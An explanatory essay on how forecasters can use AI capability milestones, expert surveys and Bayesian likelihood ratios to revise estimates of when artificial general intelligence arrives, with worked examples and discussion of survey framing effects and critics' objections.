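# Using AI capability milestones to update forecasts of when AGI arrives

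## What a milestone forecast is and how it bears on the date of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters often use milestones to estimate when AGI will arrive. A milestone is a specific capability that AI does not yet have and whose arrival can be dated, such as beating a professional at a given game or folding laundry in an unfamiliar house. Forecasters record when experts expect AI to reach each milestone, then revise their date for AGI depending on whether AI reaches it early, late or on time.

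In 2019, AI systems had just passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and had beaten professional players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. In an online discussion that year, someone asked whether such results should change estimates of when AGI would arrive or whether progress was simply on schedule.

Whether AI is ahead of schedule depends on what the schedule was. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a written one. It reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, and its chart shows a range of years for each milestone, with a circle at the year by which the researchers gave it even odds. One participant in the 2019 discussion concluded from the chart that every game result due in the first 25 years had already come in three. On a second look, the same person revised the 25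 years to ten, give or take a few. Taken at face value, the first reading means that game results came about eight times as fast as forecast, and the second about three times. Both readings leave out the chart's other milestones. Updating an AGI date on such evidence requires a more careful method than looking at a chart.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave earlier dates than in 2016 for several near-term milestones. In the panel used for comparison, however, the date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The panel was small and the shift was not statistically significant, so it may well be noise. Still, it does not support the idea that early milestones bring the AGI date forward by themselves.

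### Timelines, milestones and benchmarks

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. It gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by each year, and the median is the year when that chance reaches 50%. People usually quote only the median, which can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But all three figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median somewhere in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians of many people's answers.

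A milestone forecast is also a probability distribution over dates, so how surprising an early arrival is depends on the spread of the distribution as well as its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 30% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. If it arrives in 2026, it is four years ahead of the median but only mildly surprising.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. Reaching a chosen threshold on a benchmark, such as the human score on GLUE, can serve as a milestone. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, a forum post on how to choose milestones, describes them as "specific capabilities which lie on the path from the present day to AGI". It is often clear only afterwards whether a capability lies on that path. Chess seemed to require general reasoning until programs played it well by search. The 2019 questioner had also asked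 for a roadmap of the milestones still ahead, but the post reports no known organised set that met its criteria.

### One term, several dates

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts this and says it is hard to know how close AGI is largely because there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence.

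AGI can be defined in very different ways. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, suggested defining it as a machine that can do 95% of human occupations as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and a cost no higher than the worker's. A definition for someone worried about losing control of AI might cover only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require 90th-percentile skill regardless of cost. Few forecasts were this exact, and Muehlhauser warned that the surveys of the time might have been about "radically different things".

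Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. It may be an effect of framing, though the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the labour question followed a series about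 particular jobs. The 69-year gap is far larger than the change that a result in a video game could reasonably make to either date.

Forecasters' dates can also differ for reasons other than how they define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That definition requires more skill than the panel's. Yet in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before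 2028. The expert panel's median date was more than two decades later. The AI Futures Project had newer evidence, since it wrote in November and the panel answered in April and May, and the panel's cost and availability conditions push its date back somewhat. But most of the gap probably reflects different beliefs about how fast AI will progress.

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said so of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just unveiled (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a similar view. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra had scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. The benchmark's makers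 caution that even a near-perfect score does not prove a system is AGI.

Forecasters can also treat AGI itself as a score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses adapted human psychological tests to compare AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage an especially weak point. Such a score shows progress before AI reaches 100%, but a forecaster still has to decide whether reaching 100% is the event that matters.

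### Why nearer events are needed

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting AGI the way a weather forecaster does with rain, because AGI arrives at most once, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. The only way to test an AGI forecaster beforehand is on nearer events. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues saw their milestones partly as such a test. Their respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, which Grace and colleagues said would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

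Milestones can therefore show how accurate a forecaster is and how fast the field is moving. A good record on milestones does not guarantee a good AGI forecast, because a forecaster may understand game-playing systems very well but have no special insight into what general intelligence requires.

The alternative is to estimate when AGI will arrive from what AI still lacks, without recording when each missing capability is expected. Muehlhauser gave the example of listing hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a few other things that AI lacks, then guessing that AGI is at least 20 years away. Muehlhauser had seen nobody base such estimates on much more than gut feeling, and admitted to reasoning the same way. When long-term memory arrives, no one can tell whether it came sooner than such a guess allowed for.

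Researchers have used milestones to forecast AI for about as long as the field has existed. In a review of past predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) describes early researchers who thought chess was the key to general intelligence. He also describes a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the failure of that early optimism.

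Milestones can give only limited warning. The Metaculus essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* treats them as one way to forecast transformative AI, but says they cannot be relied on to warn of it because a sufficiently abrupt take-off could outpace them. Muehlhauser made a related point about definitions of AGI that list occupations. By the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation, it will probably be far above human level at most of the others.

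### The procedure in five steps

A forecaster chooses milestones, records when experts expect each one, and judges which have been reached. The forecaster then measures how early or late those milestones came and revises the forecast date for AGI accordingly. An invented example shows what each step involves.

In year 0, the forecaster chooses four milestones. The recorded dates are based on the pace of progress the forecaster thinks most likely, which they give an 80% chance. They give a 20% chance that all of AI, including AGI, is moving twice as fast. Three years later, the situation is as follows.

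| Milestone | Median wait on schedule | Chance by year 3 on schedule | Chance by year 3 at double speed | Position in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a professional at a new strategy game | 4 years | 40% | 70% | Arrived in year 2 |
| Translate a novel to a publisher's standard | 6 years | 25% | 50% | Arrived in year 3 |
| Fold laundry in an unfamiliar house | 8 years | 15% | 35% | Not yet |
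| Write a publishable mathematics paper | 12 years | 5% | 20% | Not yet |

The forecaster has to check carefully whether each milestone has been met. For example, a robot has folded laundry, but only in the laboratory where it trained. The forecaster does not count this because the milestone specified an unfamiliar house.

Next comes the deviation. Adding up the on-schedule chances gives 0.85 expected arrivals by year 3, and there were two, so progress looks fast. To find out how strongly the evidence favours double speed, the forecaster works out how probable this exact pattern, two arrivals and two absences, would be at each pace. If the milestones are independent once the pace is given, the probabilities multiply:

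- on schedule: 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.081
- at double speed: 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.182

The pattern is about 2.25 times as likely at double speed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of double speed rise by that factor, from 0.25 to about 0.56, which raises its probability from 20% to 36%.

If progress is on schedule, the forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by year 20, 50% by year 40 and 80% by year 80, with almost no chance in the first three years. If progress is twice as fast, AGI reaches the same chances by years 10, 20 and 40. When the two paces are weighted by their probabilities, the milestones raise the chance of AGI by year 20 from 30% to 34%. They also move the median from about year 35 to about year 32, assuming the chances rise evenly between the stated years.

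Someone who looked only at the two milestones that arrived, each in half the expected time, would have halved the wait for AGI too and forecast year 20. The careful estimate is later because it also counts the two missing milestones. It also depends on the laundry decision. If the forecaster had counted the laboratory robot, the probability of double speed would have been 63% and the median about year 27.

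This reasoning assumes that whatever sped up progress on the game and the translation is also speeding up progress toward AGI. If the cause was specific to those two tasks, such as an unusually large budget for the game or a sudden supply of translated text, the forecast date of AGI should not change.

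## Which milestones carry information about AGI

Reaching a milestone is evidence that AGI is near only if AI is more likely to reach it when AGI is near than when AGI is far off. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and is watching for one milestone by the end of 2028. The forecaster also needs to estimate the chance that AI reaches the milestone in time if AGI is coming by 2035, and the chance that it does so if AGI is not. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

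Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, which is odds of 0.67. The forecaster also thinks a milestone has an 80% chance of being reached by the end of 2028 if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 20% chance if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances, which is 4, so reaching the milestone raises the odds to 2.67, a 73% chance of AGI by 2035. If 2028 ends without the milestone, the ratio is 20% to 80%, and the odds fall to 0.17, a 14% chance. A difficult, surprising and famous feat can still have a ratio close to 1. With chances of 60% and 50%, for example, the forecast moves only to 44% if the milestone is reached and 35% if it is missed.

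The possible updated forecasts, weighted by their chances, always average to the starting forecast. In the 80/20 case, the chance that AI reaches the milestone is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%, so the average is 0.44 × 73% + 0.56 × 14%, which is 40% again. Writers on rationality call this conservation of expected evidence. It holds because AGI can arrive only with the milestone or without it, and the chances of those two cases add up to the original 40%.

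This means that anyone who would move their AGI forecast earlier when AI reaches a milestone must move it later when AI misses one. Forecasters can easily break this rule without noticing. An enthusiast may count every milestone reached as a sign of AGI and dismiss every miss as "not yet", while a sceptic may count only the misses, so each forecast can move in only one direction.

The rise and the fall need not be the same size, though. The table adds two invented milestones whose effects are lopsided.

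| Milestone, by the end of 2028 | Chance if AGI arrives by 2035 | Chance if it does not | Forecast if AI reaches it | Forecast if AI misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Weak | 60% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Rare feat | 10% | 1% | 87% | 38% |
| Near-prerequisite | 99% | 60% | 52% | 2% |

If AI achieved a rare feat, the forecast would change dramatically, but the feat's absence changes almost nothing because nobody expected it. When a milestone is something AGI could hardly do without, reaching it moves the forecast modestly, while missing it nearly rules out AGI by 2035.

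How much a milestone tells a forecaster depends as much on its deadline as on the capability. If the forecaster set the deadline for the strong milestone at 2034, AI might have a 99% chance of meeting it in the near case and 90% in the far case, and meeting it would move the forecast only to 42%.

These chances have to be estimated by judging what a milestone requires. Much of the advice on choosing milestones amounts to picking ones that are unlikely to be reached if AGI is still far off.

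### Criteria for a good milestone

In a forum post on choosing milestones, Steve Newman says a milestone should be clear, easy to judge, and mark something important in AI's progress. He also says it should bear directly on the question of interest, not be a proxy for it, and should not allow degenerate solutions, which satisfy the milestone's wording but not its intent.

Vague wording weakens even a well-chosen milestone. If it leads judges to be wrong about the strong milestone one time in five, whether or not the milestone has been reached, the chance that they announce it has been reached becomes 68% in the near case and 32% in the far case. The ratio of these chances falls from 4 to about 2, so an announcement moves the forecast to 59% instead of 73%.

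People who want clear milestones, however, tend to choose proxy tasks, which are easy to mark but only stand in for the ability they care about. Chess was a proxy for reasoning. Newman's more recent example is the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed with the help of a huge amount of training text. GPT-4 still lacked the long-term memory, reliable extended reasoning and grasp of facts that a practising lawyer needs. The exam works for people because those who can pass it usually have these abilities too. That correlation need not hold for a machine, particularly when the exam booklet contains everything needed to answer a question.

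Newman therefore prefers real tasks with economic stakes. One proposal is to have an AI attempt a random sample of open requests for fixes to public software and count how many of its changes the maintainers accept. Another is to measure the share of jobs on a freelance marketplace that an AI can complete alone. Newman notes that forecasts for self-driving cars, a real-world task, were much too optimistic, whereas forecasts for many artificial tasks were too pessimistic. This is some evidence that the two kinds of task differ as Newman suggests, though it rests on one real-world case.

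The measured success rate on real tasks could stay flat while AI improves. Once AI can handle a certain type of software fix, people use it to clear those requests, and the ones left open are those AI cannot do. Using a fixed sample of tasks would prevent this, but the solutions may then leak into training data, and the maintainers who judge the work may still change. Newman had no full answer to this.

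Milestones of the form "AI does X for the first time" are especially prone to degenerate solutions. A program called Racter had a book published in 1984, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, when that might still have sounded like a distant goal for a computer. The book is 120 pages of odd prose and verse, and it probably found a publisher only because a program had written it. Similarly, an AI could make an "unsupervised contribution to open-source software" by correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. Newman proposes requiring that the result have value regardless of who made it, and giving more weight to a growing number of successes in different fields than to a single one.

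A forecaster also has to consider the milestones as a group. Newman imagines measuring robot athletics by the number of Olympic sports in which a robot matches human champions. A robot that has mastered skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming can look closer to finishing the list than it is, because it hasn't learned any team or contact sports. Twenty milestones that all depend on one ability may carry less information about AGI than one milestone that depends on an ability AI has lacked.

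If a forecast starts at 40% and AI reaches a milestone with a likelihood ratio of 4, the forecast rises to 73%. A second, independent milestone with the same ratio raises it to 91%. But if reaching the first milestone guarantees reaching the second, the second adds no information and the forecast stays at 73%.

Newman proposed building milestones around four abilities that language models lacked at the time: long-term memory, exploring and revising over many steps, original insight, and robust reasoning. Lists like this go out of date. Newman described models that wrote their answers in a single pass, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was searching the web and using tools as it reasoned.

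### General and specialised systems

How AI reached a milestone can matter more than the fact that it did. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue with DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with techniques that did not carry over easily to other problems. Yudkowsky thinks people learned mainly that chess could be played well without general methods, and only a little about progress toward AGI. AlphaGo looked more like the product of fairly general methods applied to one game. Yudkowsky did not think its method would scale to AGI, but he took it as a sign that existing techniques would go further than expected.

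How AI reaches the strong milestone affects how much the forecast changes. Suppose the chance that someone reaches the milestone by a narrow shortcut is 15%, whether AGI is near or far. That leaves a 65% chance of reaching it by general methods if AGI is near and a 5% chance if AGI is far. If AI reaches it by general methods, the likelihood ratio is 13 and the forecast rises from 40% to 90%. If AI uses the shortcut, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 40%.

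People are unsure how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks AI completes will tend to be those whose difficulty they most overestimated. Yudkowsky calls this adverse selection against AI accomplishments. Forecasters therefore have reason to discount early arrivals somewhat, even before looking at the method behind them.

Newman excludes results from special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Such results can be scientifically valuable without showing much about general ability. The systems that beat professionals at StarCraft II and Dota 2 each played only one game, so their results also carry less weight.

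A milestone may still be weak evidence about AGI even when a general system reaches it. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a more capable version of o3 that plays chess at a superhuman level by downloading and running a chess engine, although language models themselves are mediocre at chess. This would show skill at finding and using tools, which probably matters for AGI, but a chess milestone was meant to detect a different skill. A better sign is one system reaching several unrelated milestones without separate preparation for each.

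### Scoring milestones before they resolve

A milestone can have a high likelihood ratio and still not be worth watching, as the example of the rare feat shows. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a method for finding questions whose answers would be likely to move a forecast, and for scoring those questions in advance. It applied the method to whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the method works for any event that either happens or does not, such as AGI arriving by a given date.

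A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's probability of the target event and branches on whether some nearer event happens. Each branch ends in a revised probability. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). They asked each person which plausible events would greatly change their estimate of extinction risk, and wrote 75 precise questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each of the 75, then around 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts rated random subsets of the shortlist.

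The score, called value of information, is the size of the update a forecaster expects. If *c* is the nearer event and *U* the target, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a revised probability *p* lies from the starting probability *q*:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

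McCaslin and colleagues then divide the question's score by the highest possible score, that of a question whose answer would settle *U* completely. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

For the four invented milestones, with AGI by 2035 as the target, the formula gives about 28% for the strong one, 0.7% for the weak one, 3% for the rare feat and 19% for the near-prerequisite. The rare feat has the highest likelihood ratio, but it is so unlikely to happen that it is a poor choice for someone who can follow only a few milestones.

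McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters rated nine of the 13 interview questions as more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

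Some of the scores show how much the two groups disagreed.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Share removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| AI passes a strict Turing test set for a bet (by 2030) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
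| Human–machine intelligence parity (by 2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own (by 2030) | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The parity question is nearly a question about AGI itself, and the superforecasters gave parity a 53% chance. Yet on average they would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk if it happened, while the experts would have raised theirs by a factor of about 1.4. A milestone's weight therefore depends on what is being forecast and on the forecaster's view of how events lead there. Parity would rank near the top for a forecast of AGI's date, so the ranking in the table should not be used for that purpose.

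The individual scores are also fragile. The high superforecaster score for the question about AI cutting people off came largely from one person, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. With so few raters, no difference between questions on the superforecasters' shortlist was statistically significant. The best-supported finding is the broad one that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

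McCaslin and colleagues regard the labour the method requires as its main limitation, and AI forecasters could reduce that labour. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the specialists Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

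Alexander also points out that a conditional forecast does not show cause. The economy might do badly after one party wins an election because an already bad economy helped that party win. This is a serious flaw for someone choosing a policy, but it doesn't matter for a milestone forecast. AI revenue could be a useful indicator of AGI without helping to cause it, so long as revenue tends to be higher when AGI is near.

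Nobody knows yet whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus opened ten of the project's questions to public forecasts, and the project's earliest questions resolve in 2030.

### Three objections

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought early successes in AI were no basis for predicting that the whole project would succeed. His paper *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) takes the term "first step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who criticised the AI optimists of the 1960s. Calling something a first step assumes that there is a last one. Dreyfus elsewhere likened claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

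Suppose there is an obstacle ahead that nobody has noticed. AI will then reach every milestone before it whether AGI is close or not, so those milestones are likely to be reached even if AGI is far off. If the chance of reaching the strong milestone when AGI is far off is 70% instead of 20%, reaching it raises the forecast only from 40% to 43%. Dreyfus is right that a run of such successes is weak evidence that AGI is close, and the optimists of the 1960s should have taken his objection seriously.

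But the argument works only for milestones that AI can reach without overcoming the obstacle. If a sceptic says what the obstacle is and names a task that can't be done without overcoming it, that task is a milestone with a high likelihood ratio. If AI then does the task by general methods, the sceptic should update more than anyone. If the sceptic won't name any such task, no milestone could count against their claim, so by conservation of expected evidence no missed milestone can count in its favour.

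Yudkowsky objects that no milestone will serve as a fire alarm. His essay cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students on their own reported it 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups hold back for fear of looking foolish. On this view, a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and less by proving that there is a fire. He thinks signs of AGI will be more like smoke under a door, because someone can always argue that the task turned out to be easy.

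A harder problem in the essay is that we lack the data to put numbers on milestones. To learn whether a computer Go champion reliably precedes AGI by ten years, Yudkowsky says, we would need records from something like a thousand Earths. Expert judgement may not make up for the missing data. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading pronouns, on which the best result was then 50–60%. Within months a system had reached about 70%. People who struggle to say what AI will not do in two years are poorly placed to estimate how likely a milestone is if AGI is decades away.

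Grace (2021), who led the researcher surveys, disputes the idea that people are waiting for an alarm. Groups often ignore real fire alarms, and in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment people stayed in their seats while one rang. Grace expects concern about AI to grow as evidence accumulates and as some people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, identifies no single moment when worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons became acceptable, yet people took considerable precautions against them.

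Grace's gradual picture is enough for forecasting. A milestone is useful if it changes a probability by a defensible amount, even if it doesn't convince everyone, and Yudkowsky himself updated this way on AlphaGo. But we don't have a thousand Earths to observe, which limits how exact the update can be. A forecaster who thinks the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 can say only that the milestone's arrival raises a 40% forecast to somewhere between 50% and 80%.

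Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AGI itself as a milestone. Building a nuclear weapon was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects, but they argue that neither will be true of AGI. Definitions based on economic impact depend on the world as much as on the AI, so they can't be tested in a laboratory. Definitions based on humanlike understanding depend on internal workings that are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests but may have little practical use. Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, businesses would need decades to adopt the technology widely, so a company's announcement that it had crossed the threshold would give nobody a reason to act.

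The confusion over recent claims that AGI has arrived, made without any stated definition or test, supports the point about observability. Forecasters need to define AGI before they can estimate how likely any milestone is when AGI is near. Once they have a definition, the calculation requires only that someone can eventually judge whether AGI has arrived, even if it doesn't transform the economy overnight. If adoption does take decades, that affects what the arrival date is useful for, but milestones can still help predict it.

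Forecasters persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same method to forecast something other than AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they may be wrong about AI systems rapidly improving themselves, and they want early warning of it, though they note that AGI and self-improvement could each arrive without the other. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubts that AGI will come as a single breakthrough, because AI is very strong at some things and weak at others. He calls for careful evaluation of particular dangerous capabilities, some of which may already exist. Milestones for automated AI research, which the AI Futures Project forecasts separately from AGI, are closer to what these critics want to know. A milestone that is weak evidence about the date of AGI may be good evidence about these nearer events, so forecasters have to work out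 its likelihood ratio separately for each target.

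## How experts' expected dates are collected

The examples so far took each milestone's expected date as given. That date depends on which experts researchers survey, how they word the question and how they combine the answers. The 2016 survey is a useful example of these choices because later surveys of AI researchers reused many of its questions.

### The 2016 survey, step by step

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, because people with strong views about AI's future might be more likely to take part. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The two groups came from similar regions, but respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations.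 Neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected HLMI, so these differences probably biased the results little, though the comparison could not show whether respondents were more or less optimistic than non-respondents.

Each person received four of the 32 milestones at random. This kept the survey to about 12 minutes but left few answers per milestone. Only 24 people gave a date for the StarCraft II milestone.

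The survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Labs might not try for a long time, so a milestone can become feasible by its expected date without anyone having reached it.

Half the respondents gave a number of years for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), which is the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half gave a probability for each of three periods (10, 20 and 50 years), which is the fixed-years framing. Each person supplied three points on a curve showing the chance that the milestone would be feasible by a given year.

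Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here *t* is the number of years after the survey, *F(t)* is the chance that the milestone is feasible by then, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The fit adjusts only the shape *k* and the scale *θ* to minimize the total squared error, so it usually cannot match all three points exactly. For someone who answers 5, 10 and 20 years, the best curve gives about 12%, 48% and 92% at those dates, instead of 10%, 50% and 90%. Every gamma curve also levels off at 100%, so the method cannot record a belief that AI will never do something.

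To get a group forecast, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves year by year and found the year when the average reached 50%. Suppose three people's curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% ten years out. The average is 50%, so the group's median date is ten years away, even though two of the three gave very different probabilities.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Approximate date |
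|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 | 2022 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 | 2025 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 |
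| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 43.4 | 2060 |
| HLMI | 45 | 2061 |

The respondents expected AI to produce publishable mathematics less than two years before machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, so they apparently saw it as one of the last things AI would manage. The distant milestones also leave more room for surprise, because AI could beat the date for mathematics by decades but the date for Angry Birds by three years at most.

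Each range in the survey's chart runs from the year when the average curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. The ranges show how uncertain the respondents were, not how much the dates might have changed if a different 24 people had answered.

### How wording moves the dates

The two framings are mathematically equivalent, so someone who answers "40 years" when asked how long until HLMI is 50% likely should also answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 40 years. Yet AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results by the research group that ran the survey, reports median answers of 40 years to the first question and 30% to the second. The table shows the same comparison for several occupations, using respondents' median answers before any curve fitting.

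| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The two framings seem to disagree more when the expected date is further away. For truck drivers, both give a 50% chance within ten years. For surgeons, one gives a 50% chance within 30 years and the other within 50. For AI researchers, one gives a 50% chance within 50 years, while the other gives only a 10% chance over the same period.

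Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The framing effect persisted in the 2023 survey. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. The unexplained gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour in the 2023 survey also appeared in 2016, when the combined forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. The respondents also gave a later date for automating AI research than for HLMI, even though HLMI includes AI research.

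The survey also estimated dates indirectly, by asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone had worked for ten years and thought the area had covered 20% of the distance, the remaining 80% would take 40 years at the same pace. Respondents never have to give a date, so this method avoids some of the framing problem, but it depends on them knowing how far away the goal is.

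Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

### Using one answer to correct another

These inconsistencies matter because a milestone update uses one expected date to correct another. Some distortions cancel out. Suppose people expect a milestone in 5 years and AGI in 40 under one wording, but 10 and 80 under another. The milestone then arrives after 5 years. The first answers imply that progress is on schedule and AGI remains 40 years from the survey date. The second imply that progress is twice as fast as expected, which halves the AGI estimate from 80 years to the same 40.

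The distortion does not cancel out if the forecaster takes the milestone's date from one wording and AGI's from the other. Halving the first group's 40 years to AGI because the milestone arrived earlier than the second group forecast would give 20 years, which neither group's answers support. A forecaster should therefore take both dates from the same survey and wording, and preferably from the same people.

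A correction based on truck driving may remove little of the distortion in a date for AGI, because the 2016 answers suggest that wording stretches distant dates more than near ones. Forecasters also cannot use milestones to decide whether to start from the estimate for HLMI or the one for full automation. If AI were moving 1.5 times as fast as the respondents expected, simple division would shorten the HLMI estimate from 45 years to 30 and the full automation estimate from 122 years to about 81.

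### What changed from survey to survey

*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports the 2019 survey, which differed in design from the 2016 survey. New respondents received a less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which required machines to be collectively able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues also re-contacted the 2016 respondents and asked them about HLMI under the old definition, but could match only 49 people's answers across the two surveys.

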